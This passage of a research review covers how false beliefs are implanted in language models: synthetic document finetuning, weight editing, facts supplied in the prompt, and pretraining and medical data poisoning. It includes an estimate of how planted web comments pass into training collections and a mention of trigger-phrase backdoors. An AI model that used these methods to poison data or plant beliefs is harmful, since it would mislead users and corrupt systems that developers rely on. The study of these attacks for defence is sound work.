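Downstream tasks are practical, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. A model that uses the false claim will set the oven to 450 °F. Questions about causal implications don't mention the claim. One is about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would require stricter precautions. The third kind of test is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. To estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, for example, a model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

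All of these are entailed questions, but their answers are less strictly determined than those in RippleEdits or MQuAKE. No rule determines how much a hotter oven adds to a budget, so another language model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or with the truth.

SDF and prompting both produced high rates of responses that fitted the false claims, except on downstream tasks for egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, often implanting one aspect of a claim without a coherent account of the rest. With SDF, some claims affected answers about distant subjects. For example, the false law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Although all the documents were in English, the models were just as likely in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean to give answers that fitted the claims.

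The original model already gave many answers that fitted the false claims about events after its cutoff, because the real events were surprising and the false versions seemed more likely. High scores on these claims are therefore weak evidence that training worked. Rates on downstream tasks and causal implications also can't be compared directly, because the judge had different instructions for each. It set aside unclear responses on downstream tasks, but on causal implications it usually counted a response that mentioned none of the false details as fitting the truth.

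A response can also mention a claim without the claim changing its conclusion. In one question, the models had to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model's answer cited the invented Fibonacci research and came to $66 million. The prompted model's answer also mentioned the invented effect but came to $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the claim. Even the $66 million is hard to attribute to the claim, because it was calculated with larger classes and an extra $12.7 million from research partnerships. The judge looked for specific false details in the reasoning, so a high score on these estimates doesn't necessarily mean that the claim changed the final numbers.

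### Challenge and longer reasoning

Prompting matched SDF on many of these tasks but did much worse when someone questioned the claim. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced the prompted models' belief in the claim but only slightly reduced the SDF models' belief. When asked about the Kansas vote in this test, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

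In another test, the model was shown a passage containing the claim, told that a model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The SDF model quibbled over a six-week abortion ban and again said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model identified the actual error. In four-turn debates with a second model, the SDF models usually kept to their claims and argued back. In the Kansas debate, the model attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the original description. Some of this resistance may therefore come from documents that contain answers to objections, which a false sentence alone would not.

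Detailed evidence reduced belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the full description of the real world. But a search that returned the false description raised the original model's belief in the claims about as much. The drop therefore seems to reflect how readily these models accept search results rather than a particular weakness in implanted claims.

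Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would expose the false claims. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways while prompting it to look for contradictions. None of the four consistently reduced belief in the claims. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. In one response about cakes, it wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that, so they provide little evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer.

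In several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models' answers reflected the false claims at least as much as the smaller models' answers did.

### Why some claims fail

SDF was least reliable with egregious claims, and sometimes the same model used a claim in one setting and rejected it in another. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither SDF nor prompting worked well for egregious claims in the hardest test, where the model saw full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and had to say which was more likely.

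The experimenters trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents to find out how many SDF needs. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. On direct questions, belief in subtle claims and in events before the cutoff was already high at 10,000 documents. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using 40,000 different ones for plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. With 40,000 different documents, 80% of answers to open questions were consistent with this claim. The share fell to 50% when the experimenters repeated 2,000 documents for the same number of training steps.

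The probabilities a model assigns before this training can help predict which false claims it will adopt. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the training worked. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker predictor.

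Sun and colleagues found the opposite for spillover, where more surprising passages caused more priming. An implausible claim may therefore be less likely to change the answers that depend on it and more likely to change unrelated ones. But nobody has measured both effects on the same claims, and the Outlandish texts were single passages, not thousands of documents.

### What the form of the text contributes

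SDF uses both more text and more varied text than training on short statements. To isolate the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety had little effect on direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks and questions that depended on the claim without asking about it directly.

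The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. In one version, every document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This reduced belief only in egregious claims. Training still implanted the more plausible ones, even though the original model could recognise the notice when asked about it. Labelling false text as false may therefore not protect a model that trains on it. The only version that prevented implantation throughout used conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the false facts were true.

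*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, by Zhang, Li and Wu, suggests why the form of the text matters. A model trained on "The capital of France is Paris" can reduce its error by learning that "Paris" tends to appear near "France" and "capital". This is enough to answer a direct question, but may not let the model use the fact in reasoning.

They tested this with invented countries, capitals and animals for which the capitals were famous. One set of texts stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings. In the other, each passage referred to the answer indirectly. A real-world version would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. Paris appears no closer to France than London or Rome does, so the model has to work out the connection. The results for LLaMA 3 8B were:

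| Test | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning that uses the fact | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-hop question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on plain statements, the model had learned which words belong together, but it was about as likely to name the city after "The capital of Andoria is not" as after "The capital of Andoria is". After training on indirect references, it was much less likely to name the city after "not".

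A test with real facts gave a smaller difference in the same direction. On multi-hop questions from MQuAKE about recent changes, accuracy was 27.4% before training, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references. Accuracy on direct questions was about 98% after training on either kind of text.

This account explains only part of SDF's success. Most SDF documents state their claim openly, so the relevant words still appear together, and stating the claim more directly made the documents more effective. Variety may also help by making the model predict the consequences of a claim as well as the claim itself. Unlike most of the claims in the SDF experiments, the invented facts also did not contradict what the model already knew.

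How well a model learns a fact also depends on the training task. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, took 126 true facts, mostly about events of 2024, and presented each in four forms: a question with its answer, a sentence with a missing word or phrase, a French sentence to translate into English, and a sentence to convert into structured data. They trained separate models on each form and tested them with new questions about the facts. The average scores were 48% after training on questions, 32% on missing words, 17% on translation and 20% on structured data. Most models had scored 5% to 10% before training.

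A likely reason is that a translation task supplies the whole fact in its prompt, so the model can produce the right output without storing the fact. A question or fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves out the answer, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. Some of the advantage of training on questions may also come from the fact that the tests use questions.

Even training on questions transferred poorly to broader uses of the facts. The five models answered 45% to 61% of direct questions correctly, but only 21% to 30% of questions that required applying the same facts. Jan and colleagues trained on one question per fact, which gave the models far less opportunity to learn each fact's consequences than thousands of documents would.

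### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

Researchers can also test SDF on statements that a claim makes more likely without strictly implying them. A small experiment did this with two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Each model trained on documents about one of three claims: the false baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, or the idea that mathematics gives different results in different places. The discovery of a new dwarf planet, for example, would make it more likely that schools had updated their science lessons.

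The experiment used a probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements by the model's internal activity, to estimate how likely the model considered each statement. The table shows the average change in probability after training:

| Claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: its consequences | 8B: the claim | 8B: its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
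| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Variable mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the change spread to the claim's consequences in all three cases, while in the larger model it clearly did so only for the mathematics claim. But the smaller model's estimates also changed for unrelated statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, while the larger model's estimates for these mostly stayed the same. Some of the apparent spread in the smaller model may therefore be part of a broader change in its estimates. A general rise in probability can't explain all of it, because the opposites of the consequences became less likely for two of the three claims. The averages are rough because there were only 20 statements of each type per claim.

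These results are consistent with the finding that larger models believe implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, because that comparison used questions about the claims themselves, not their consequences.

The probes also became worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the gap between the probes' average probabilities for the two groups fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning texts reduced it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar type of text can have a similar effect without any false claims.

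Slocum and colleagues observed another kind of spillover in the 70B model, whose answers mentioned the subject of its training where the original model's wouldn't have. For instance, advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy could mention Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, if the model had been trained on false claims about the drug's approval. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced these mentions but didn't eliminate them. The measure counted both true and false mentions of the subject, so it doesn't show how often the training made unrelated answers wrong.

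### Supplying the false fact in the prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They prefixed each training document with the fact it was about and trained the model to predict only the document. At test time, they supplied facts the model had never seen in training.

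The method worked better with more training facts. On simple questions about facts not used in training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. The model also worked out consequences of false claims. When told in the prompt that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, it calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and presented the founding date as something it remembered.

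Most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. After training on 4,000 facts, about 60% of answers on facts from RippleEdits and a fact-checking dataset followed the false fact without citing the prompt, compared with 76% on facts from the original generator.

Ordinary SDF still produced more resistant beliefs than putting the fact in the prompt. The trained model maintained the fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the untrained model with the fact in its prompt. But the separate SDF models did better when questions assumed the true fact or a user pushed back.

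SDF's stronger effect also came with more spillover. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were real, such as the mineral olivine, and others were names invented for the test, such as "orrenite". None of the questions required the model to use the implanted claims. The table gives the average probability of the answer "real":

| Model | Real things | Invented things |
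|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Models trained by SDF on one false fact each | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Model trained to use facts in its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 |

The 25 SDF models still recognised real things but were much more likely to accept invented ones. Their scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. It isn't clear that the false claims caused this change, because there was no matched control trained on true documents about unfamiliar things. Confident text full of new names might have a similar effect even if it were all true.

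### Whether the models believe the claims

A model could give answers that fit a false claim merely because it is imitating its training documents or playing along with a premise. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure "belief depth", which requires a model to repeat the claim, apply it in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge.

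One experiment tested whether the SDF models were only playing along by comparing them with a model without this training that was told to pretend the claims were true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it was also much less likely than the SDF model to maintain subtle claims and false accounts of past events. The SDF models therefore weren't simply doing what a model does when told to pretend, although this doesn't rule out every other form of imitation.

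Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, but stricter probes could distinguish all but the most plausible of these claims from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models disbelieve the claims, since the probes may be detecting quirks of the training documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise.

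Sutradhar and Roger are more cautious, using "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes a fact. They also tried further training that rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the prompt as its source, but acknowledge that this could teach it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes. This distinction matters for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Before the extra training, it followed about 90% of the false facts after being trained on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it followed them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

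Someone who wants to know which answers a false document will change may not need to know whether the model believes the claim, as long as the tests cover the relevant uses. Belief matters more for predicting behaviour that nobody has tested. The model trained on the false law of gravity would seem to believe it if tested only on physics problems, but would seem to reject it if tested only on criticising a text.

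## Tests with realistic misinformation

Most of the experiments so far used invented false claims or true texts with one detail altered. Misinformation that people share often changes several details of a true report. A model trained on it may learn only some of those changes.

### The bushfire posts

In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had actually reported taking legal action against 183 people, some of whom received only a caution, and charging 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

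Tian and Rizoiu, who also designed the guessing game about capitals, trained a small model on these posts. They call it Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix but Qwen3.5 in the main text. They trained one version on the false posts, one on corrected versions of the same posts, and one on neutral background text, with three random seeds for each. The 100 false passages made up 4,500 of the 256,000 training tokens, or 1.76%. All three versions were also trained on true passages about the wider police action, which included the figure of 183, so a model could learn that number without seeing a false post.

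The experimenters then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. No prompt contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson at all. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on every label behind this table:

| Training text | Answers that claim arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of charges |
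|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The original model made no arrest claims. After training on the false posts, it made them in 15 answers, 13 of which were to prompts that didn't mention arson. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim in seven of nine answers. Seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

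Correcting the posts prevented most of the arrest claims but didn't teach the model the facts. After training on corrected posts, the model often generated the incorrect claim that police had charged 14 people. The neutral models made fewer of these mistakes, probably because they rarely gave a number of charges.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across the three seeds, the models trained on false posts claimed arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers. Cutting the false passages from 100 to 25 in one run didn't reduce the claims (6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 with all 100), but one run isn't enough to tell whether the number of passages matters.

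### Separating the number from the wording

Because the posts changed two things together, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied them separately. The passages gave either 24 or 183 people, and described them either as facing charges over alleged deliberate fires or as arrested for arson. Three models trained on each combination, and each model answered four questions written before the training:

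| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers that claim arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The arrest claims came entirely from the wording. A model trained on the wrong wording produced the arson story even when the number was correct, while a model trained on the right wording with the wrong number never did. On the 12 earlier prompts, the arrest wording also produced at least 14 and 16 false claims in 36 answers, and the charges wording produced none. Passages with the two wordings also differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain such a clear difference.

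The arrest wording also kept the true account out of the models' answers. Models trained on the charges wording mentioned charges in 6 to 8 of their 12 answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never mentioned them. But even training on accurate passages produced a fully correct statement in only one of 12 answers, so these small models learned fragments of the story in every condition.

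The false claim therefore appeared in answers to questions that weren't about it, but there is little sign that it changed any advice. In one answer, the model based a recommendation on the invented arrests, but this didn't happen with the other seeds, and some control models also based advice on things they had made up.

### Decisions that depend on the number

In another test, the models answered 16 questions about how many people police had charged. The true number is 24. The models answered the questions about a quarter of the way through training and again at the end, and a fixed rule checked whether the number in each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100.

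The models trained on false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at the first check and in only 3 at the second. But wrong outcomes under the rule rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models kept the impression of a large number after the exact value faded.

Wrong outcomes also rose in the neutral control, from 55 to 68, again often because the model answered 133, so the false posts probably didn't cause the rise itself. The difference between conditions at the end of training is better evidence of their effect. The rule then gave 86 wrong outcomes after false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. None of the final models gave the true number.

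Every decision in this test also comes from the rule rather than the model, so the results show what a wrong number leads to but not how a model would reason with it. A test in which the models made the choice themselves was uninformative because they got 2 of 12 right in every condition.

Accurate information in the prompt made a large difference. When four further prompts explained how charges differ from other legal action, the models trained on false posts made no arrest claims in 12 answers, although three answers still gave a wrong number of charges. An assistant that looks up reliable sources might therefore answer correctly while its weights still hold the false story, and answer incorrectly when it has no source.

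These results come from one family of claims and one model with about 1.5 billion weights. Larger models might retain the number better, or might have already learned enough about the fires that the posts would change their answers less.

### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) ran an early medical test in *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*. They inserted 1,038 false medical facts into GPT-J by editing its weights directly, with the same kind of change as ROME. One false fact was that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high. After the edits, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 99.7% of the original prompts and 95.0% of paraphrases. They also had the model write text in response to related prompts, and 79.8% of the time it was closer in meaning to the false fact.

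That last score is weak evidence of propagation, because a model can raise it by using the right vocabulary. An edit saying that aspirin treats cancer made the model write more about genes, cells and chemotherapy, which brings a text closer to the false claim whether or not the model has inferred anything from it. The evidence that the edits did no other harm is even weaker. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before, but this average can hide errors in other facts about the same drug, which is where Cohen and colleagues found much of ROME's damage.

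The journal version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), added a test in which false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36.0% of Llama-3 8B's answers. This figure includes any changed answers that had been wrong before. The results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern older models and an attacker who can alter the weights, whereas most misinformation would reach a model through its training data.

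Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of misinformation in training data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced some of the text on them in the Pile, a large public training collection, with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the main altered versions replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections gave more misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

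Tian and Rizoiu single out the study for its blinded clinical review, in which reviewers judged whether generated passages were harmful without knowing which model had written them. Such a review can catch unexpected errors, unlike a test that compares two fixed answers. The study also included models trained on unaltered text for comparison, so training alone doesn't explain the extra harm on other subjects. But a count of harmful passages doesn't show whether a particular falsehood spread to answers about a related drug or whether the model became less careful about medicine in general.

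The experimenters then lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of all the training data. According to TechSpot, over 7% of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information, but models trained on clean text also make medical mistakes, so this figure alone doesn't show how much harm the misinformation did. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Babatunde Carew, a physician who summarised the study for the site JournalFeed, notes that the experiments used only one training dataset and gives a P value of 0.038. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result deserves some caution. The evidence is stronger for larger shares of misinformation.

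A dose of 0.001% is a lot of text in a large training run. For Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, Alber and colleagues estimate that it equals 40,000 articles. That is about 20 million tokens, roughly the amount Slocum and colleagues used to implant a single claim, though their text was far less diluted by other text.

The poisoned models scored about the same as the controls on five medical benchmarks. Like MMLU in the spleen experiment, these tests may include few questions that involve the altered facts, and multiple-choice questions give a model less room for harmful advice than free writing does. The team instead checked the model's output against a database of known medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where senior author Eric Oermann works.

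### Whether instruction training removes false preferences

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. This could weaken what the model learned from false text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some of the poisoned text favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and some made false comparisons, such as saying that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They used 50 comparisons of each type. For each comparison, they put 40 questions in the training data and kept ten others for testing.

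After both stages of later training, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen product or the false fact more often than clean models did, by at most about 25 percentage points. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that California is larger than Texas, with made-up areas for both states. The test questions only reworded the trained comparisons, so the experiment shows that false answers to target questions can survive later training. It does not show whether the effects on answers that depend on those false claims also survive.

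Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning can persist at a dose of 0.001%, but they found this with a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish. They didn't test false beliefs at such low doses.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did test them, with smaller models and three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned:

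| Model size (weights) | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Model size made almost no difference to the preference before instruction training, but afterwards the larger models kept much less of it. At 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-weight model's preference fell from +11.2 to +2.3 points. The small differences that remain in the larger models could be noise, because the test used only three pairs of companies and 20 items for each.

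The larger models lost more of the preference even though they had seen the false text more often. Larger models got more training data, so a fixed 0.1% share meant more repetitions of the false text. Each pair of companies had only 40 training texts of roughly 50 tokens, so the largest model must have seen each text more than 20,000 times. Ordinary misinformation is more varied, and variety helped the claims in Slocum and colleagues' study affect answers to indirect questions. The heavy repetition may therefore have produced a strong but shallow preference.

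The format of the text may also matter. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant, and the results in the table above come from text in a similar format. When Graf and colleagues removed the conversation labels, the effect was about as strong before instruction training, but it vanished afterwards in the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points). Misinformation on the web rarely looks like a chat with an assistant, so experiments that use this format may overstate how well its effects survive instruction training. In the medical study, however, the false text took the form of articles, and TechSpot reports that instruction training didn't undo the harm.

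### How false text reaches training data

All these experiments place the false text directly in the training data. A real web page has to pass through several steps before a model trains on it, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often a false comment on a public page would make it through. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for open training collections, and replaced existing comments in the copies with false ones, without posting anything on live sites.

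About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the false comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for a training collection called Dolma 3. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Most of the losses had little to do with the false text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with the false text. The filters check things like language and writing quality, and a fluent false statement can do well on both. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. About two-thirds of the false preferences survived this rewriting, while strings of nonsense mostly did not.

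For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments could in principle affect about twice as many documents, but only if every page that allows comments had a false one. The 0.13% also can't be compared directly with the 0.1% dose in the pretraining experiments, because it is a share of pages and the dose is a share of tokens. The false comments averaged about 38 words, a small part of most pages, so their share of the tokens would be much lower. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and it may be too high if sites block unwanted comments in ways that don't show in the archived pages.

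### Evidence from released models

None of the models in these experiments is much like a deployed assistant. Zhang and colleagues' models came closest, but they were trained on only about 5% of the full text collection used as their source. Commercial models are larger, train on far more text and go through more extensive instruction training. Many also search the web and can repeat false claims they find there. In November 2020, for instance, Amazon opened an inquiry after Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Tian and Rizoiu attribute these answers to the online sources Alexa selected, so the incident isn't evidence that a model learned a falsehood in training.

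Tracing a false answer to training requires knowing what the model trained on, which companies rarely publish. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) therefore looked at released models with open training data. It asked four instruction-trained models about the evidence for medical claims that have no good support, such as that chelation therapy treats cancer. The models denied the claims in 85% of responses and supported them in 10%. Among the three models with open training data, a claim seemed more likely to appear in a model's answers when a larger share of the relevant documents supported it. In the two models where the study compared the two measures, this share predicted the answers better than the number of supporting documents did, which suggests that true text on the same subject offers some protection.

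This is the pattern one would expect if ordinary web falsehoods affect released models through training, but it is only a correlation. Claims with many supporting documents may also be more plausible, and a model might accept a plausible claim without having been trained on it. Ruling this out would require training a second model without those documents, which is very expensive at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which developers plant a few harmless behaviours in a large training run at different doses and check which remain in the finished assistant.

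## Evidence from inside the model

Testing a model's answers can show that a false fact has spread, but not why it affected some answers and not others. Researchers have looked for the reason in the gradients that determine how training changes the weights, and in the hidden states that a model passes from layer to layer as it answers.

### How a training step on one fact changes another answer

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. Let g_x be the gradient for the answer in the training text, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France, and g_y the gradient for some other answer. One training step moves the weights θ a short distance along g_x:

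θ′ = θ + ηg_x

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The other answer's log-probability changes by

Δ log P(y) = g_y · (θ′ − θ) + terms of order η².

If η is small, the last terms are negligible. Substituting ηg_x for θ′ − θ gives

Δ log P(y) ≈ η(g_x · g_y).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Training on the first answer makes the second more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) sums these dot products over training steps to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. For a single weight matrix, the formula reduces to the key overlap that would explain why errors about Nvidia spread to AMD.

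The example below uses invented numbers for a model with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Answer | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: Berlin is the capital of France | (3, 1) | 10 | +1.0 | 0.1% → 0.27% |
| Entailed: the Spree flows through France's capital | (1, −1) | 2 | +0.2 | 10% → 12.2% |
| Neighbour: Madrid is the capital of Spain | (−2, 1) | −5 | −0.5 | 90% → 54.6% |
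| Unrelated: the population of Poland | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 | No change |

This step damages the neighbour answer more than it helps the entailed one. The formula allows this because the dot product depends on which weights the answers share, not on whether one fact implies another. The dot product is also symmetric, so to a first approximation, training on the capital changes the river answer as much as training on the river answer changes the capital, even though logical implication often runs in only one direction.

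The approximation fails when steps are large. With a learning rate of 1, it predicts that the target's log-probability will rise by 10, which would multiply its probability by about 22,000, from 0.1% to an impossible 2,200%. The gradient actually shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the answer, so the gradients have to be recalculated over many small steps and the contributions added up. *Estimating Training Data Influence* suggests checking the approximation by comparing the predicted change at a step with the actual one. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the plain dot product isn't quite the right quantity for them.

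Fine-tuning often stays close enough to this approximation for it to be useful. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as the theory predicts when the task was framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the dot products between examples changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Gradients measured before training can therefore give some indication of influence later on. But these experiments adapted models to tasks and subject areas, and reversing a fact that a model knows well may move it further from its starting point.

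### GradSim

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether gradients predict propagation. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts:

GradSim(x, y) = (g_x · g_y) / (‖g_x‖ ‖g_y‖)

GradSim divides by the lengths of the gradients, so it compares only their directions. This helps because, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains, a few unusual examples have very large gradients, which makes their influence look greater than it is. In the invented example, GradSim is 0.45 for the Spree and −0.71 for Madrid.

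Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, using facts from RippleEdits. In one case, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, so his main language should change from English to Arabic. They compared GradSim with the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the right answer, and with the rise in the right answer's log-probability. Edits tended to carry over to related answers more when GradSim was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

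The impressive correlation supports the gradient account less than it appears to. GradSim uses the gradients for the old answers, the United States and English, while the formula uses those for the new answers. ROME and MEMIT also don't take small steps along a gradient that covers all the weights. GradSim therefore seems to measure whether a model stores two facts in overlapping places, which is related to the formula but doesn't test it directly. The results also fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and unsuccessful edits. If so, part of the correlation may reflect whether an edit worked at all rather than how far it spread.

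High gradient similarity can also produce the wrong change. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar. When asked about his language, the models often answered "Syria" as well. For such questions, GradSim was higher for the edited object than for the correct answer. In a bilingual Chinese and English model, GradSim between the two languages was close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. These cases fit the idea that answers with overlapping gradients change together.

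However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and spillover, meaning changes to answers that should have stayed the same, such as other facts about the edited subject. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to propagation. But its formula doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes, so GradSim should have predicted both if shared gradients explained both. The gradients of the old answers may be the wrong ones for predicting spillover. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to a causal test with their experiment that replaced realistic invented names with random identifiers.

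### Knowing two facts without combining them

Gradients describe how training on one fact changes the answer to another question, but not how a model combines two facts to answer a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, isolated this step by using invented facts, so models couldn't have already seen the answers.

They created 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop question.

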